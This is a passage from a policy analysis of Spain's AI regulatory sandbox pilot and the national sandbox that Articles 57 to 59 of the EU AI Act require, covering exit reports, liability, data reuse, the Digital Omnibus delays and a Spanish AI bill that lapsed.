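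The guides are the best evidence for this case. Any company can download them, and they came out nearly eight months before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk requirements were then due to apply. AESIA expects a Commission working group to use them as a basis for European guides. But they came out two years later than the government had planned in 2022. The project's cost stayed at about €4.3 million, or roughly €390,000 for each system that finished, although the per-system figure is a little misleading because the pilot's main purpose was to produce guidance for everyone else.

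There is much less evidence for the claim about competitiveness. The ministry has given no figures on sales, investment or time saved, and neither version of its closing release quotes a participant. Twelve systems would be too few for a statistical conclusion in any case, especially since the firms volunteered and SEDIA chose the strongest applications. An ordinary small company might find the same work harder.

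Still, the pilot should have produced useful measurements. If SEDIA followed its plan, it has a diagnosis of each system at the start, a self-assessment at the end and an estimate of the effort in between. It could publish these without naming firms, which would show which requirements companies most often failed and roughly how much work it took to meet them. Providers have an incentive to rate themselves generously, which would weaken the comparison, but it would still be more informative than the number of diplomas awarded.

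These figures would naturally appear in the public report of conclusions that the decree promised, but SEDIA had apparently not published it by the end of August 2026. SEDIA repeated the promise at the information day, where it listed a results report separately from the updated guides. The closing release and the August stocktaking mention only the guides as published results, and AESIA's page of guides doesn't include the report.

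### What was first

The headline of the closing release calls the pilot the first AI sandbox "de Europa", while the text calls it the first in the European Union. The EU claim is better supported, because Ahern's August 2025 count found no other sandbox running in the EU. The release makes no comparison with non-EU European countries.

Spain can therefore claim to have run the first national sandbox in the EU for trying out the AI Act's high-risk requirements on companies' systems, but not the first Article 57 sandbox.

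## The sandbox that the AI Act requires, and what Spain has yet to set up

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox, and Spain doesn't have one yet. It closed the pilot in June 2026, and the bill that would have created a successor lapsed when parliament was dissolved that October. The sandbox must now be "operativo" (operational) by 2 August 2027, so passing a law by then won't be enough.

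A country can open its own sandbox, share one with other member states, or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. It may also add regional or local sandboxes.

### From the plan to the exit report

Suppose Tamiz, the invented CV-ranking firm, wants to test its rebuilt model in an Article 57 sandbox. It can bring the new model but not the version already on sale, because the sandbox is for systems not yet on the market. Under Article 57(5), Tamiz and the authority first agree on a plan.

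During the tests, the authority explains what the law requires, helps Tamiz look for risks and checks whether its remedies work. If Tamiz wants to rank real applicants, it and the authority must agree on specific safeguards for them. CVs contain personal data, so the data protection authority has to supervise that part of the tests.

If the tests show that the model marks women down, Tamiz must deal with the problem. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the tests or Tamiz's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the Commission's AI Office. The English text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires "adequate mitigation" of significant risks. The Spanish text says "reducción adecuada" (adequate reduction), which is slightly more literal, but the duty is the same.

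At the end, the authority writes an exit report ("informe de salida") on what Tamiz did and learned. If Tamiz asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Tamiz may use both documents to show that it complies with the Act. Market surveillance authorities (which police products on sale) and notified bodies (outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments) must take the documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". The report creates no presumption that the system complies, so Tamiz could still fail the assessment.

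How much the report helps depends on the product. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, so the report could save a face-recognition company time with its outside assessor. Tamiz would assess its own program, so the report would help it mainly if an authority later inspected the program.

The Commission can read the report only if the provider agrees, and publishing it requires the agreement of both the provider and the authority.

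### Damages and fines

Participants remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to others. As in the pilot, an applicant whom Tamiz's model wrongly rejects can sue under the ordinary rules.

The authorities may not, however, fine Tamiz for infringing the AI Act if it respects the plan and the conditions of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith ("de buena fe"). For example, if the authority wrongly tells Tamiz that its logs are detailed enough, it may not fine Tamiz for relying on that guidance. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

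It is unclear whether the protection from fines covers firms that are already providers. The sentence on liability covers "proveedores y proveedores potenciales" (providers and prospective providers), while the sentence on fines mentions only "proveedores potenciales". The English text has the same gap. Tamiz already sells an AI system, so a strict reader could argue that it is a provider and therefore unprotected. That reading would make the sandbox least attractive to the most experienced firms, and the better view is probably that Tamiz is a prospective provider of the new model. But the EU amended several other paragraphs of Article 57 in 2026 and did not change this one.

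### Common rules and free access for small firms

Article 58 tells the Commission to adopt implementing acts, which are detailed EU rules, so that 27 countries don't end up with 27 kinds of sandbox. The acts must cover selection, procedures and the conditions for participants. They must also guarantee that:

- any provider that meets transparent and fair criteria can take part;
- applicants receive a decision within three months;
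- small firms and start-ups pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs that the authority may recover fairly;
- the length of a project suits its complexity, and the authority can extend it;
- participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU.

Under the Act, sandboxes should also keep up with demand. The pilot had 12 places for 44 applications, and a permanent sandbox that turned away most applicants would be hard to reconcile with this.

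Article 58 sets the Commission no deadline for these acts, so national authorities must open a sandbox by a fixed date with no guarantee that all the common rules will be ready. In July 2026, the EU added to the 2024 list of what the acts must contain. They must now also cover governance, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between national and EU bodies.

### Reusing personal data

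Article 59, the clearest legal permission in the scheme, lets someone who lawfully collected personal data for one purpose reuse it in the sandbox to develop, train and test an AI system for another. The system must protect a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services.

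The conditions are strict. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements and be unable to use anonymous or synthetic data instead. The work must not lead to decisions about the people concerned. The developer must keep the data in a separate, isolated and protected processing environment, something close to a software sandbox, which regulatory sandboxes do not usually require. Personal data created in the sandbox may not leave it, and the developer must delete the data when its participation ends.

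The pilot system that processes transcripts of emergency calls in Galicia looks like a natural candidate, but Tamiz does not, because private recruitment isn't on the list. Tamiz may benefit more from the new Article 4 bis, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, whether or not they are in a sandbox.

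### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The original deadline for national sandboxes was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Reglamento (UE) 2026/1744 del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo*, Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2026) postponed it to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, when Spain had six days left to meet the original deadline.

The EU also postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product law. The legislators blame the postponement, in the recitals, on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

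If a Spanish sandbox opens on the last permitted day, in August 2027, and takes the full three months to answer its first applicants, Tamiz will hear in early November, a month before it has to comply. The pilot needed more than a year to take its participants through the requirements. A sandbox that opens so late will be useful for later products, but it can hardly prepare the first companies that have to comply.

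The Omnibus also allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to open a sandbox "a escala de la Unión" (at Union level) for the systems the Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small and medium-sized firms would have priority, as would "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. Access to national sandboxes, however, is still free only for small and medium-sized firms.

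Makers of machinery are now less certain of access to a sandbox. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where Articles 57 to 59 apply only to the extent that machinery law has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must add those requirements to the machinery rules, and they must apply by August 2028. The pilot admitted an Airbus system as machinery, but a similar system might have to wait for a place in an Article 57 sandbox.

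### Could the pilot count?

| | The pilot | An Article 57 sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Royal Decree 817/2023 | AI Act and the Commission's implementing acts |
| Who runs it | SEDIA | A competent authority; AESIA under the lapsed bill |
| Exit document | Certificate and assessment of results, with no set weight in a conformity assessment | Exit report and, on request, written proof, which assessors must take into account favourably |
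| Fines | No law suspended; high-risk duties not yet applicable | None under the Act for those who follow the plan and guidance in good faith |
| Personal data | Ordinary data protection law | Ordinary law, plus reuse under Article 59 for some public-interest systems |
| Duration | 12 to 13 months planned, with one timetable for all | Depends on the project and can be extended |

The pilot can't fulfil the Article 57 duty, because Spain must have a working sandbox by August 2027 and the pilot has closed. Article 57 also doesn't convert older schemes into the new kind. Paragraph 4 leaves other sandboxes under national law unaffected, which allowed the pilot to continue but didn't give its certificates the effects of an exit report. A country may join an "existing" sandbox, but one that no longer operates provides no coverage.

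The Spanish government likewise did not treat the obligation to set up a sandbox as already met. In the explanatory memorandum of its AI bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), it proposed repealing the pilot's decree because Spain had to establish a "nuevo" (new) sandbox. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) presented the pilot as a step Spain had taken ahead of the European obligation.

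### The bill that lapsed

The government approved the bill on 26 May 2026. The bill would have named Spain's AI supervisors, set the penalties for breaking the AI Act and regulated sandboxes in its third chapter. AESIA would have run the sandbox that the Act requires.

Other authorities could have opened additional sandboxes in their own fields if the bill made them market surveillance or notifying authorities. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the notified bodies. Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Good Use and Governance of AI* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists the main supervisors, including the national and regional data protection agencies, the central bank, the securities and insurance supervisors and the judiciary's governing council. Each authority would have had to show that it had enough resources and publish annual reports.

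A regional ministry or a university could not have opened its own Article 57 sandbox. The government reasoned that participants join for legal certainty, so the advice must be uniform and match the view of whoever will later enforce the law. The restriction is sensible, because a company gains little from a favourable opinion that another authority can ignore.

The bill mostly uses the AI Act's term, "espacio controlado de pruebas para la IA", though one sentence of the memorandum has "espacios de pruebas controlados". The memorandum also describes what the 2023 decree establishes in two ways, as an "entorno controlado" in one place and, in the repeal clause, as an "espacio controlado de pruebas para la IA", a term the decree's title does not use. The drafters evidently regarded the terms as interchangeable. The ministry's press release calls the pilot the "Sandbox de IA" and the new sandboxes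 "entornos de pruebas".

Congress published the bill on 12 June, the day of the pilot's closing event, and sent it to the committee on economic affairs, trade and digital transformation. Members had until 30 June to propose amendments. The bill was still in parliament on 5 October, when the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called an early election. The BOE's *Real Decreto 806/2026, de 5 de octubre* (2026) dissolved both chambers and set the vote for 29 November. In *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, an article for the public broadcaster RTVE, Caballero (2026) listed the regulation of AI among the measures that would lapse with the dissolution.

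The new chambers will first meet on 23 December 2026, a little over seven months before the sandbox deadline. The old bill spent four months in Congress without passing, and somebody must now introduce a new one. A future government could perhaps save time by creating the sandbox by decree, as its predecessor did with the pilot. The memorandum argues that the whole system of supervision needs a statute, and its most convincing reason is that only a law can establish penalties. If Spain opened a sandbox before passing such a law, the promise not to fine participants would be worth less, because Spain would still lack the national rules for imposing those fines. Spain could also share another country's sandbox, though that would be awkward for a government that advertised the first one in the EU.

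### Should a sandbox relax the rules?

People who want legal relief for sandbox participants reasonably complain that there is too little incentive to join. A participant spends staff time and opens its files to an authority that may later inspect it. In return it gets advice, some of which is in AESIA's free guides. It may not need a sandbox to test a high-risk system in real conditions, since Article 60 allows such tests elsewhere and the Omnibus extended that option to more products. They also argue that the authority can't learn what would happen without a rule if every participant must obey it. Spain's financial sandbox partly follows this logic.

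The exemption would benefit the company while other people bore much of the risk. Tamiz chooses to enter a sandbox, but the applicants it ranks may have no real choice. AESIA also could not waive an EU regulation on its own authority. Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, but only within the limits of the law. Full relief would also help the company less than it might seem, since a company doesn't need to complete the conformity assessment while it is still developing the system.

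The Spanish technologist Justo Hidalgo argued in July 2026 that the sandbox should offer guidance without relaxing the rules. One reason to agree is that participants must comply fully as soon as they leave. If Tamiz tests a model under lighter rules, it learns whether the model works but not whether the company can legally sell it. An exemption would also have done little for the nine applicants to the pilot that failed to show that their systems were high-risk.

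One weakness of guidance is that companies can learn to live with a bad rule. The Act partly addresses this by requiring each authority's annual report to include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. Revision is slow, but a change in the law applies to everyone. The Omnibus, for example, gave companies with Annex III systems 16 more months to comply, whether or not they had entered a sandbox. For high-risk AI, guidance combined with protection from fines seems the better option, provided that the authorities settle the doubt about existing providers.

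Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, raised two worries in 2026. One is regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to favour the firms it is supposed to control. The Spanish bill would have given some grounds for this worry, because AESIA would have advised Tamiz, written its exit report and later supervised the same program on the market. Officials who have approved a design may be reluctant to find fault with it. According to the bill, separating these jobs would destroy the legal certainty that companies come for. The Act leaves the authority's corrective powers intact and requires public annual reports. These safeguards help, but they are incomplete while individual exit reports can stay secret. Spain could reduce the risk cheaply by having different officials write the report and carry out later inspections, and by making publication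 of at least a summary of the report a condition of entry.

Ponce Solé's other worry is weak coordination. Under the bill, a bank testing a credit-scoring system might have dealt with the central bank, the data protection agency and AESIA, and several of these could have run their own sandboxes. Specialist supervisors do know their sectors better than a single AI agency could. The government planned a joint committee under AESIA to promote consistent criteria, and it wanted the authorities responsible for policy and fundamental rights to take part in each sandbox. But according to Management Solutions, the committee's criteria would not have bound the judiciary's council or the independent administrative authorities. Coordination would have depended on goodwill where a company most needed a single answer. A new bill could fix this by requiring all the authorities involved to sign the sandbox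 plan.
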